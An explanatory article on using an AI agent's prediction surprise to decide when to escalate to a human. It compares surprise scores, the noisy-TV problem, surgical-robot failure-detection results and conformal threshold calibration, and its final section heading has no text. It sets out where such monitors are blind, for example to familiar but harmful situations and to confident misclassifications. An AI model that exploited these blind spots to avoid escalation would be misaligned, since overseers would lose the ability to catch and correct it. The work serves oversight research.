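# Using an AI agent's own prediction surprise to decide when to call a human

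## What prediction surprise is and why it might be used to call a person

Prediction surprise is the mismatch between what an AI agent predicted it would observe and what it then observed. An agent here is a system that chooses actions toward a goal and receives observations in return, such as one that steers a robot arm or works through files and web pages. Some researchers have proposed using this mismatch to trigger human oversight. When it grew large enough, the agent would pause and hand the decision to a person, which is usually called escalation.

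A warehouse robot reaches for a box on a shelf and closes its gripper. Just before, its software predicted that the next camera image would show a gap on the shelf and the box in the gripper. Instead, the image shows the box still on the shelf. The cause of the mismatch is unclear. The gripper may have slipped, the box may be heavier than usual, or the camera may have frozen on an old frame. The robot could try again, continue to the next step with an empty gripper and risk turning a small fault into a large one, or stop and call the floor supervisor.

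Someone has to decide when to call a human, because one supervisor cannot watch every grasp of fifty robots. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the oversight of continuously running agents as a problem of allocating scarce human attention. In this view, an agent needs explicit criteria for when to pause, and they must weigh the downside of interruption against the risk of an irreversible error. Prediction surprise is an appealing criterion because it can set off the same alarm for different failures, such as a slipped gripper or a frozen camera, without anyone having to list them beforehand.

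### The predict-and-compare loop

The robot repeatedly predicts, acts, observes and compares its prediction with what it observed. Its world model makes the predictions. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) defined a world model as a module that learns to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. At each step, the module receives the current observation and the action the controller has just chosen, and predicts the next observation. Its training target is the observation that arrives, so no person has to label the data.

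Including the action matters because it changes which observations are surprising. The model should predict a gap on the shelf after the robot grasps an item, but the same gap is surprising if the robot has only driven past.

Prediction error is the distance between the predicted and actual observations. It is the simplest example of a surprise score, which is any number computed from the world model that should rise when events differ from the model's predictions. An alarm goes off when the score, or a running total of scores, crosses a threshold the designers set.

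World models differ in what they predict, and so in what can surprise them. The robot models in *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) take in the history of observations, the task and a sequence of actions. Some predict video, while others predict a single value for how well the attempt will turn out. The robot in *Fail2Progress* (2025) predicts the relations among objects that should hold after each skill in a plan, and registers a failure when the observed relations differ. In the warehouse, a model that predicts every pixel will produce an error when a lamp flickers. A model that predicts only relations will not, but it will also miss a crushed box that is in the right place.

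### Novelty, surprise and uncertainty

People often treat novelty and surprise as the same thing, both in everyday speech and in much of the technical literature. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, separate them by mechanism. Something is novel if nothing close enough to it is in memory, and surprising if it violates an expectation, however familiar it is. In their example, a driver who thinks the key fob has just unlocked the car is surprised to find the door locked, despite having met locked car doors many times. For a warehouse robot, a kind of package absent from its training would be novel, while a familiar forklift parked across an aisle that is always clear would be surprising but not novel.

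*Novelty is not surprise* makes the same distinction more formally. It defines surprise as a property of a transition, measured by how unexpected the next state is given a world model, the current state and the chosen action. Novelty is a property of a state and measures how rarely that state has occurred, regardless of what anyone expected. According to the summary in Wu (2015), *Computational Curiosity*, the psychologist D. E. Berlyne had distinguished surprisingness from novelty before either work, because surprisingness requires one stimulus to raise an expectation and a later one to contradict it.

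Not everyone accepts that surprise and novelty have separate mechanisms. *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty* (Alspector, 2021) argues that both begin when an observation fails to match an expectation, and that the agent can tell them apart only by checking whether it has met the thing before. A live fish in a desert is surprising but not new to an agent that has already seen fish. Under either view, a supervisor who gets an alarm based only on prediction error cannot tell whether the robot has met something new or something familiar in the wrong place.

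Barto and colleagues think that surprise often, perhaps always, accompanies novelty, provided that the agent is always predicting something that the new item contradicts. A machine may not always be making such a prediction. If the robot lifts a carton of a kind it has never handled, and its model predicts only that the carton will leave the shelf, the prediction comes true and its surprise score stays low.

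A related term in machine learning is out-of-distribution (OOD), which describes an input unlike the data a model was trained on. For example, if a robot was trained only on images of a brightly lit warehouse and a power cut leaves only red emergency lamps on, every frame it sees is OOD. A common way to detect OOD inputs is to estimate how densely the training data fill each region of possible inputs and flag any input that falls in a sparse region. Barto and colleagues object to calling this novelty detection, because an improbable event may have happened before and be remembered. The method is still useful because a model's outputs are less trustworthy on OOD inputs.

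Uncertainty can also be divided into epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could remove it. For example, a robot that has never lifted a bag of sand cannot predict how the bag will sag, but after a few hundred lifts it can. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, such as the way parcels tumble out of a chute, and no amount of data removes it. Alspector illustrates the difference with a telescope and a model that predicts where a planet will appear. If the recorded light centers on a different spot, the model needs correcting. If the light centers on the predicted spot but spreads more widely than expected, the model of the planet is sound and the instrument is noisy.

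Prediction error doesn't distinguish between the two. Barto and colleagues repeat the standard example of a television showing static. Each frame is one of a huge number of equally likely patterns, so nobody can predict it and the error never falls, yet there is nothing to learn from the screen and nothing to report. A supervisor would want to be called about the sand but not about the static.

### Where the idea came from

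Robots compared predictions with observations long before anyone proposed using the result to call a person. Munson (1971) argued in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* that a robot whose software cannot fully model its surroundings must be able to monitor whether its plan is succeeding. Fikes (1971) described a program that did this monitoring in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*. It ran on a wheeled robot with a push bar and a television camera at Stanford Research Institute. The STRIPS planner supplied the actions and the facts that should hold before and after each one.

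Fikes describes an expected run in which the robot has to push three boxes together. On its way to a box, it bumps into another box that is not in its model, backs off, takes a picture and adds the obstacle to the model. It then reaches the place where the first box should be and touches nothing, so it takes another picture and corrects the box's position. Later it finds that a door marked as open in the model is closed, and the planner works out a route through two other doors. The robot does all of this without calling a person. Before each step, the program tests only the facts on which the rest of the plan depends. The unexpected obstacle changes none of those facts, so the robot tries the same action again.

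Later planning research kept this pattern and expanded the response. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced a framework for agents that reason about their own goals. *A Review on Learning Planning Action Models for Socio-Communicative HRI* (Arora, Fiorino and colleagues, 2016) describes the framework's cycle, in which the agent monitors its expectations while a plan runs, detects a discrepancy, builds an explanation and sets itself a new goal. *Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder) classifies the kinds of expectations such agents check and attributes part of the growing interest in them to safety.

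A separate line of work used surprise for nearly the opposite purpose. Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, rewarded a controller whenever its world model's expectations did not match reality. The controller would seek out situations that the model predicted badly, the model would improve there, and the controller would move on as the reward faded. Schmidhuber soon pointed out that in a partly random environment the reward never fades, so the controller fixates on whatever is inherently unpredictable. The remedy was to reward changes in the reliability of the predictions instead of the error itself. Schmidhuber (2010) later listed this change as the step from a 1990 version to a 1991 one. An alarm based on raw error has the same weakness, because it would keep calling a supervisor about events that are inherently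 unpredictable.

*Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (Itti and Baldi, 2005) defines surprise as how far an observation shifts an observer's beliefs about which model of the world is right. Under this definition, static soon stops being surprising because its random pixels no longer shift any beliefs. Surprise also depends on the observer, so the same data may surprise one observer but not another, or the same observer at one time but not another.

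The idea of calling a person comes from robot learning. *FARM* (2026) reviews several systems that switch control between a robot and a human expert. In one of them, HG-DAgger, the human operator decides when to step in. EnsembleDAgger uses disagreement among several models as a proxy for low confidence, and ThriftyDAgger combines novelty with estimated risk to allocate a limited number of interventions.

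In the two-page workshop paper *Adaptive Governance through AI Prediction Errors*, Yoshimura (2025) applies the idea to regulation. Yoshimura proposes that AI systems report trends in their prediction errors to regulators and operators without revealing their algorithms. A large enough rise would prompt an intervention, such as a requirement for human oversight. For example, a self-driving car's errors might rise in bad weather, on unfamiliar roads or under deliberate attack. Yoshimura presents no test results but outlines simulations and user studies that could provide them. The weakest step in the argument is treating prediction errors as signs that a system has drifted from what society expects. A model that predicts traffic does not represent society's expectations, and heavy rain can increase its errors even when no ethical issue is involved.

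Calling a person is only one possible response to surprise. In *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (2026), the agent treats a situation as unforeseen when its surprise exceeds a threshold, and responds by reasoning for longer.

### Surprise, concern and the four links

An agent's surprise score measures how far an observation is from the agent's model. It does not account for what is at stake, for whom, or whether anyone can fix it afterwards, all of which affect how concerned a person would be. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) similarly argues that surprise shows that the agent's knowledge is incomplete, not how severe the harm might be. An agent that stops at every surprise will therefore interrupt people when nothing important is at stake.

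*Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*, by Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues, counts an anomaly as a problem only if it blocks one of the agent's existing goals. Unexpected loud music is a problem for a roommate studying for an exam but not for one doing laundry. In the paper's simulated harbor, an underwater vehicle clears mines from a shipping lane. A mine in an unexpected spot is always an anomaly, but it is a problem only inside the lane, where ships will pass. This test is sensible for an agent deciding what to do next, but too narrow for deciding when to call someone. A child standing in a warehouse aisle may block none of a robot's goals, since the robot can drive around, but the supervisor would want to know at once.

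A surprise trigger can work only if four conditions hold: the situation that needs review is unfamiliar to the agent, the unfamiliarity raises the surprise score, the alarm comes in time, and the person who receives it can help. The trigger can therefore be unreliable even if each condition usually holds. For example, if each held nine times out of ten, independently of the rest, all four would hold about two times out of three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). These figures are only illustrative.

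A situation can be familiar to an agent and still need human review. For example, a robot that stacks boxes in front of a fire exit every evening can predict the result accurately, so its surprise score stays low even though the exit is blocked. More practice improves its predictions and lowers the score further, but doesn't teach it to keep the exit clear.

The score may not rise even when a situation is new to the agent. Almohammadi and colleagues imagine a hospital monitoring agent that encounters a rare but harmless heart irregularity. The agent has no category for the unknown, so it classifies the rhythm as cardiac arrest and administers a high-voltage shock. Because it is confident in that classification, any score based on its confidence would give no warning.

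Prediction error can be measured only after the agent acts, because the prediction has to be compared with the outcome. With the box on the shelf, this wastes a few seconds, but a shock, a bank transfer or a deleted database may already have done harm by the time the alarm goes off. Disagreement among several models can be measured before the agent acts, which is one reason to consider scores other than prediction error.

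Whether calling a person helps also depends on the person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that automation leaves people least prepared for rare events, where human oversight matters most. What the person can see matters too. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level detail, and recommends judging oversight by the quality of the intervention and the recovery that follows, as well as by detection. The design in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) takes this into account by separately estimating whether the robot can cope alone and whether a person's intervention would improve matters. A surprise score is at best indirect evidence about whether the robot can cope, and it doesn't measure whether the supervisor could do any better.

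## Choosing a measure of surprise

Designers can measure the mismatch between a prediction and an observation in many ways, and their choice affects which events set off an alarm. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) analyzes 18 mathematical definitions from research on the brain and behavior, a field with no agreed definition of surprise. It starts from an older division between "puzzlement", which measures how puzzling an observation is, and "enlightenment", which measures how much it changes the observer's beliefs. Squared prediction error and negative log-likelihood measure puzzlement, while Bayesian surprise measures enlightenment. Two other common scores, disagreement among models and random network distillation, measure how unfamiliar a situation is to a model, without needing an observed outcome.

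### Squared prediction error

The simplest score is the squared distance between the prediction and the observation. If the model predicts x̂ and the robot observes x, then

squared error = ‖x − x̂‖²

For an image, this adds up the squared differences over all the pixels.

Prediction error on raw pixels is usually a poor measure of surprise. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments with prediction error as their only reward. Agents that predicted pixels did badly in every environment where the researchers compared methods, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the error. Most systems therefore use an encoder, a network that compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers called a latent state, and measure the error between the predicted and actual latent states.

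The encoder determines what can surprise the agent. One encoder in the study learned to keep whatever helps to identify the agent's action from the images before and after it. This filters out scenery that the agent cannot influence, but Burda and colleagues note that it may also filter out important things outside the agent's immediate control. That could matter more in a warehouse than in a video game, because the encoder might filter out a person walking into the aisle.

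Even with a good encoder, squared error treats prediction errors of the same size as equally surprising, no matter how predictable the situation was.

### Negative log-likelihood

Some world models predict a probability for every possible observation instead of a single best guess. Designers can then score an observation by how improbable it was:

negative log-likelihood = −log p(x | history, action)

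This score, also called Shannon surprise or surprisal, is low for probable observations and high for improbable ones.

Suppose two models both predict that a parcel will slide 10 centimeters down a chute, and it slides 14. The squared error is 16 for both. But the first model predicts a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 centimeter, and the second a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, using natural logarithms,

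negative log-likelihood = ½ log(2πσ²) + (x − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first model's score is about 0.9 + 8 = 8.9, and the second's is about 2.3 + 0.5 = 2.8. Under the first model, the parcel slid four standard deviations too far, which should almost never happen. Under the second, it slid one standard deviation too far, which is ordinary. A supervisor would want to know about only the first case.

The benefit of using negative log-likelihood instead of squared error depends on the model predicting a different spread in different situations. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that if the predicted bell curve has the same spread in every direction and at every step, the two measures rank all observations in the same order and differ only in scale.

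The predicted spread also has to be about right, because a model that greatly overstates its uncertainty will miss real failures. If a model had a standard deviation of 40 centimeters for the same chute, its score would be 4.6 for a slide of 14 centimeters and only 4.7 for a slide of 30.

Likelihood has another weakness: the score rises with the randomness the model predicts, even when the outcome matches the prediction. If the parcel slides exactly the predicted 10 centimeters, the model with a standard deviation of 4 still gives a score of 2.3. The model with a standard deviation of 1 gives only 1.4 for a slide of 11 centimeters, which it predicted less well. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) makes the related criticism that Shannon surprise conflates how improbable an event is with how much anyone learns from it. One remedy is to divide the squared error by the variance the model predicted,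 σ², which adds no penalty for a wider curve. For an error of 4 centimeters, this gives 16 for the model with a standard deviation of 1 and 1 for the model with a standard deviation of 4.

### The noisy TV problem

Random events, such as static on a television, keep raw prediction error high no matter how long a model trains. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) notes that coin flips, like static, would attract an agent rewarded for its prediction errors.

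*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a 30-by-30 grid world in which the size of the problem can be calculated. In half of the grid, each visit to a cell produces a fresh pattern of 200 pixels, each on or off with equal probability. The best possible prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, which is always wrong by 0.5. The distance between prediction and observation is therefore √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07, and training cannot reduce it.

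In the chute example, the model with a standard deviation of 4 is in a similar position. If its estimate of the spread is right, its squared error will always average 16, because that is the variance of the slides. The same squared error from the model with a standard deviation of 1 would mean that something had changed, so raw error alone does not distinguish the two cases.

A surprise alarm with a single error threshold can call too often in some places or miss problems in others. Suppose a robot's error is usually near 1 in a quiet aisle, 4 when it drops a box there, and 7 beside a chute of tumbling parcels. With a threshold of 3, the robot calls the supervisor every time it passes the chute, while a threshold of 8 prevents those calls but also misses the dropped box. A score that accounts for the expected spread at each place avoids this trade-off.

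Early attempts to fix the problem came from research on curiosity. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces them, starting with Schmidhuber's proposal to reward an agent when its prediction errors fall and ending with encoders that keep only what the agent can affect. These encoders fail if the agent has a remote control for the television, because the static then depends on its actions. Burda and colleagues tested this by putting a television that the agent could control in a simulated maze, and found that the agent could reward itself without making progress. A warehouse robot's actions can also have unpredictable results, such as when it tips a crate and the contents scatter.

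"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" (Burda et al.) lists four causes of prediction error: too little training data, randomness, a model that lacks necessary information or is too simple, and training that fails to find the best model. Only errors caused by too little data are a sign that the robot has met something unfamiliar. A robot that cannot see behind a shelf, for example, will keep making errors about what comes out from there, even if nothing about the shelf is random or new.

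### Bayesian surprise

Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero when they are the same. In Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, the beliefs concern the latent state, z, which is the model's compressed description of the current situation:

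Bayesian surprise = KL[ p(z | history, observation) ‖ p(z | history) ]

The first distribution is the model's estimate after the new image arrives, and the second is its prediction beforehand. The history includes the action just taken.

Suppose the latent state has only two possibilities: the box is in the gripper or it is still on the shelf. Before the image arrives, the model assigns a 95% probability to the box being in the gripper. If the image raises this to 99%, the KL divergence is about 0.02. If the image lowers it to 1%, the divergence is about 2.9. An image too dark to change the probabilities gives a score of zero, even though a robot that cannot see needs help.

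Zollicoffer and colleagues decide when to raise an alarm by comparing the divergence with other divergences from the same model, so they don't have to set a threshold by hand. The score is useful only if the latent state carries information from the images. In a training fault called posterior collapse, the latent state stops depending on the images, so the two distributions nearly coincide whatever the camera shows, and the score stays near zero.

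A Bayesian surprise score that measures changes in beliefs about the current latent state may stay high on TV static. Each frame contains a pattern the model could not have predicted, so it can keep changing those beliefs. Itti and Baldi's version instead measures changes in beliefs about how the world works, and it falls as the static continues. A Bayesian score therefore doesn't necessarily solve the noisy TV problem.

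The version based on beliefs about the world has a different weakness, which *Mutual Information Surprise* calls increasing stubbornness. If a robot has made 9 successful grasps in 10 attempts, another failure lowers its observed success rate from 90% to about 82%. After 9,000 successes in 10,000 attempts, the same failure lowers the rate by less than 0.01 percentage points. An experienced robot's beliefs would hardly change at the first sign that its gripper had broken, though the failure matters just as much.

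### Disagreement among models

Another approach is to train several world models on the same task, starting each from different random values, and measure how much their predictions differ. For N models with predictions x̂₁ to x̂_N and an average prediction x̄,

disagreement = (1/N) × Σ ‖x̂ᵢ − x̄‖²

In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) rewarded agents for seeking out disagreement, partly because agents that sought out prediction errors got stuck in random environments.

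Disagreement can avoid the noisy TV problem because models trained on enough examples of a random process should all predict its average. Three models trained on thousands of parcel slides might predict 9.8, 10 and 10.2 centimeters. Their disagreement, measured as variance, is about 0.03, even if the next parcel slides 14 centimeters. For a bag of sand, an object missing from their training data, they might predict 4, 10 and 17 centimeters, and their disagreement would be about 28. *URLB* (2021), a benchmark for agents that learn without task rewards, also explains that randomness produces high error but low variance across models once the agent has explored a place thoroughly.

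However, models can agree and all be wrong. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested this in Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. They trained three models on top of the same fixed image encoder, then compared 200 pairs of runs that were identical until something changed in one of them.

When the floor became slippery, the error in the predicted position of the block rose to 2.79 times its usual value, and prediction error in the latent state, measured after each step, rose to 2.08 times. Disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual value. An alarm based on disagreement flagged 2% of the slippery runs, fewer than the 5% it flagged when nothing had changed. A change in lighting, which didn't affect the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its usual value, more than any physical change did.

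Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to the models not using the block's motion. Each model received three recent frames, from which it could in principle have inferred that motion, but removing the motion from the frames made the predictions hardly any worse. All the training data had the same friction, and on a normal floor the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current image and action were nearly enough to make the predictions. On the slippery floor, all three models left out the block's motion, and training more models in the same way would not fix this. The experiment covers one task, and the three models had only about 5% of the original model's training steps, but the original model also didn't use the block's motion.

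Disagreement was more useful for judging difficulty in familiar conditions. Among ordinary situations, it identified the quarter with the largest one-step prediction errors at an AUROC of 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A designer can therefore use it to find familiar tasks that the robot predicts badly, even if it does not detect that the floor is wet.

### Random network distillation

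Random network distillation (RND) gets a similar signal from a prediction task that has nothing to do with the future. It uses two neural networks. The target network, f, has random weights that never change, so it turns each observation into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The predictor network, f̂, trains to reproduce those numbers on the observations the agent has met. The score is the remaining error:

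RND score = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor should do well on observations like those it trained on and badly on others. Burda and colleagues, who introduced RND, demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit the predictor had trained on, the lower its error on new images of that digit.

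RND removes one source of the noisy TV problem, since the target network always produces the same output for the same input. But *URLB* lists RND among the methods that can still be affected by it. Each frame of static is a new input, and a predictor that has not learned to generalize across these frames may keep making errors on them. For this reason, *Curiosity-Critic* tests two versions of RND, one that receives the agent's position and one that receives the random pixels.

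A predictor can also generalize too well. If it were powerful enough, it could copy the target network on every input, and the score would then be low for everything. Burda and colleagues saw no sign of this with the digits. However, *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that the signal fades as the predictor adapts, and that the method depends on good initial values for the random network.

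*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the limit of infinitely wide networks, the squared RND error is proportional to the variance of an ensemble with the same architecture. This explains why RND resembles disagreement, and it supports using RND in place of an ensemble to save compute. It also suggests that RND, like an ensemble, can miss unusual physics when the image looks normal.

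*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) uses RND to predict robot failures. The robot's policy, the network that chooses its actions, computes an internal representation of the current observation, and RND scores how unfamiliar that representation is. But a policy can often succeed despite an unfamiliar observation, so the method also scores how uncertain the policy is about what to do next. It raises an alarm only when both scores are high over a short period.

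Their second score is the entropy of the paths the robot generates, because variance can be a misleading measure of uncertainty. A robot that can pass an obstacle on either side may generate some paths to the left and some to the right. The variance is then high, even though each path may be good. Entropy is low when the paths form a few tight groups and high when they are scattered.

### Scores before and after the action

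Prediction error, negative log-likelihood and Bayesian surprise all need the observation that follows an action. Disagreement and predicted spread (the variation the model expects among possible outcomes) are available before the action, as are an RND score for the current observation and the entropy of the proposed actions. Only these earlier scores can trigger a call to a human before the agent does something it cannot undo, such as pouring a chemical into the wrong tank.

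Scores available beforehand, though, can reflect only what the agent's inputs already contain. Khan and Šiljak point out that a planner imagining the next several steps from a single image cannot detect that the floor has become slippery. The models will make the same predictions as before and disagree by the same amount. Disagreement also becomes less informative as the planner looks further ahead. In familiar conditions, its rank correlation with the actual error fell from 0.56 at one step to 0.22 by 15 steps.

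An agent can partly get around this by using the error from earlier actions to decide how cautious to be about later ones. The safety filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares predicted latent states with those inferred from observations as the robot works. It uses recent errors to estimate how far off the next prediction could plausibly be, then judges the robot's safety by the worst case in that range, so larger errors make the robot more cautious.

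The same idea suggests taking small, reversible steps first. A robot could nudge a heavy crate and check how it moves before lifting it over a walkway. But some irreversible actions can't be tried out first. Even after many small, successful bank transfers, an agent has little evidence about whether the account number on the next large one is correct. For actions like that, the designers need a rule that the agent calls a person regardless of the surprise score.

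### Comparing the scores on surgical robots

Measuring how much the choice of score matters requires testing different scores on the same failures. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called FoMo-FD. The robots had learned four tasks from human demonstrations. Picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post were simulated, while pulling back tissue and inserting a shunt (a small tube) were done on a real surgical robot with synthetic tissue.

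The researchers collected 320 failed runs, covering 20 kinds of failure, and 80 successful runs. The failures included dropped needles, misplaced rings, blood on the camera and commands that the robot executed inaccurately. Ninety happened naturally, and the researchers caused the other 230, for example by making the gripper open. For each task, they used conformal calibration on 19 other successful runs to set the alarm thresholds. An alarm counted as a detection only if it came after the failure had begun.

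FoMo-FD's world model learns only from successful demonstrations. An encoder compresses each camera image into 2,048 numbers. The model takes the last four compressed images and the next four commands, and learns the range of images normally seen after the robot carries out those commands.

The model learns this range using a method called flow matching. For each training example, the method pairs a point of random noise, x₀, with the compressed image that actually followed, x₁, and draws a straight line between them. The model learns the direction and speed of travel at points along these lines, given the history and commands. After training, it can start from fresh noise and follow the learned directions to produce a plausible next image.

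To score an observation, FoMo-FD runs this process backwards. It starts from the image that actually arrived and follows the directions in reverse until it reaches a point in the noise, x̂₀. The score is that point's squared distance from the center, in units of the noise's standard deviation, σ:

flow-based score = ‖x̂₀ / σ‖²

An image mapped back to noise should land at an ordinary point if it often follows a similar history and commands, and unusually far from the center if it is abnormal.

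In the chute example, if the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, a slide of 14 centimeters leads back to a point 4 units from the center and scores 16. If the standard deviation is 4, the same slide leads back to a point 1 unit from the center and scores 1. For a bell curve, this score equals the squared error divided by the predicted variance, but flow matching can also learn ranges with other shapes. If a ring normally settles to the left or right of a post, both positions can lead back to ordinary points, while a position in between may not.

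The table gives the results for a camera on the robot's wrist and a fixed camera overlooking the workspace. Prediction error, predicted spread and the flow-based score all used the same world model. The single-image flow score, logpZO, is based only on the current observation, not earlier ones.

| Score | Wrist: failures caught | Wrist: false alarms | Fixed: failures caught | Fixed: false alarms |
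|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-based score | 95.6% | 2.5% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Flow-based score without commands | 83.4% | 3.8% | 46.9% | 2.5% |
| Single-image flow score | 61.9% | 2.5% | 47.2% | 2.5% |
| RND | 42.2% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 1.2% |
| Prediction error | 19.7% | 7.5% | 23.4% | 1.2% |
| Predicted spread | 4.1% | 0% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

The false alarm rates are shares of successful runs, so 2.5% means 2 runs out of 80. With the wrist camera, prediction error caught fewer failures than the flow-based score and gave three times as many false alarms. A poorly placed threshold doesn't explain the gap, because when Huang and colleagues chose thresholds afterwards to allow 5% false alarms in each task, prediction error still caught only 29.1% of failures, compared with 96.9% for the flow-based score.

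Huang and colleagues suggest that prediction error does badly because it compares the outcome with a single predicted image. If tissue can fold in several normal ways, most successful runs will differ from that image, so the threshold has to be high enough to let them pass. Many failures then stay below it. Predicted spread has a different problem because it ignores the actual outcome. The spread may be low when the model predicts that the needle will stay in the gripper, and it does not change if the needle falls.

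The result held up across four training runs with different random starting points, averaging 93.4% of failures caught and 4.7% false alarms. Natural failures were harder to detect than deliberate ones (87.8% caught, compared with 98.7%), and the lower figure is probably a better guide to ordinary use. The alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began, which may be soon enough to pick up a dropped needle but not to prevent a cut.

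In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order for two of these scores. A technician remotely controlled their two-armed robot as it handled cables in a data center, and the main failure was dropping a cable. Predicted spread caught 95.1% of failures, compared with 87.5% for prediction error and 91.3% for logpZO. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation a prediction can be right by chance, so a low error is weaker evidence of safety than a low predicted spread.

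Both explanations can be right, because the failures differed. In one of the cable failures, the robot was pulling at a cable that was already plugged in, and predicted spread rose quickly before the cable fell. The situation was already unfamiliar, so a score that doesn't depend on the outcome could give a warning. Many of the surgical failures, by contrast, began suddenly in the middle of normal work. The models also differed, because Ward and colleagues trained theirs to predict spread directly, while Huang and colleagues measured it across 16 sampled predictions.

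The surgical comparison deserves more weight because it covers 320 failures, while Ward and colleagues tested only 9 failed runs and 7 normal ones. Their thresholds also allowed false alarms in about 12% of normal runs. Still, their results are a good reason not to dismiss predicted spread for every robot.

The flow-based score was much weaker from the fixed camera, where it caught 46.2% of failures. Huang and colleagues think this is because the signs of many failures appear close to the tip of the instrument, which the wrist camera films up close. The score caught 18 of the 20 insecure needle grasps and 19 of the 20 dropped rings from the wrist camera, but none of either from the fixed camera. With either camera, it caught every case of blood on the lens, which affects the whole image.

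With the fixed camera, the flow-based score also did badly when the needle started in an unfamiliar position, catching 3 of 20 failures while the single-image score caught 19. The flow-based score measures how unusual the latest image is given the ones before it, so it can miss a scene that was abnormal from the start. Raising an alarm when either score crossed its threshold increased the fixed camera's detection rate to 64.1% and caused no false alarms in the successful runs.

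## Setting the alarm threshold

Designers must choose how high the surprise score has to be before the agent calls a human. They could collect scores from both normal and failed runs and pick the threshold that best separates them. But failures may be rare, causing them deliberately can break equipment, and nobody can list them all in advance, so designers often use normal runs alone. This lets them control how often the alarm goes off when nothing is wrong, but not how many failures it catches.

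### Conformal calibration

The usual way to do this is conformal calibration. It works with whole runs, where a run is one complete attempt at a task, such as taking a box from a shelf. The designers choose the highest false alarm rate they will accept, α, and then follow four steps:

1. Record N normal runs that played no part in training the world model.
2. Keep only the highest surprise score from each run.
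3. Sort these N scores from lowest to highest.
4. Use the score at rank ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

Suppose a warehouse team records 19 successful grasps and accepts a false alarm rate of 5%. The threshold's rank, counting up from the lowest score, is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest score. With 100 grasps, the rank is 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, which rounds up to 96, so the threshold is the 96th lowest score.

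The method works because a new normal grasp, if it is no different in kind from the 19 recorded ones, is equally likely to take any rank among the 20 scores. It will therefore have the highest score one time in 20, or 5%. With 100 recorded grasps, the new one sets off the alarm only if its score is among the top 5 of 101, which happens slightly less than 5% of the time. The argument holds however the scores are distributed, so it applies equally to prediction error, disagreement or any other score.

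The number of normal runs, N, limits how low the false alarm rate, α, can be. α must be at least 1/(N+1), as Huang and colleagues specify for their surgical robots. A rate of 5% therefore needs at least 19 runs, and a rate of 0.1% needs at least 999.

The "+1" in the formula matters most when there are few runs. If a team with 10 runs left it out, it would calculate the rank for a 5% false alarm rate as 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, rounded up to 10. The threshold would then be the highest of the 10 scores, which a new normal run exceeds one time in 11, so the real false alarm rate would be about 9%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes a robot failure detector based on relations among objects, omits this correction and therefore treats its false alarm rate as approximate.

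### What the guarantee covers

The counting argument assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Grasps by the same robot at the same shelf on the same morning are roughly exchangeable. If the team calibrates in March and the gripper pads have worn smooth by December, the December grasps are not exchangeable with the March ones, and even successful December grasps may have higher scores.

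If the assumption holds, the chance of a false alarm at any point during a new successful run is at most α. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states this guarantee, provided there is no distribution shift. Ward and colleagues warn that deployed robots do not strictly meet this condition, because their surroundings, operators and hardware all change, and that successive measurements from a robot are correlated. Keeping one score per run handles correlation between steps within a run, but not wear that builds up across runs.

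The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of normal runs that a team might have recorded. Any one team has a single set, which may happen to contain only easy grasps. If the grasps are independent, the chance that none of the 19 recorded scores is in the top 10% of normal scores is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. So roughly one team in seven that aims for a 5% false alarm rate would have a true rate above 10%. With 100 grasps, only about one team in 40 would.

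Calibration does not guarantee that the alarm will catch any failures. If the surprise score were a random number unrelated to the robot, conformal calibration would still keep false alarms to 5% of normal runs, and the alarm would catch about 5% of failures. Römer and colleagues point out that a guarantee about detecting failures would require data from failures.

### Rates per step and per run

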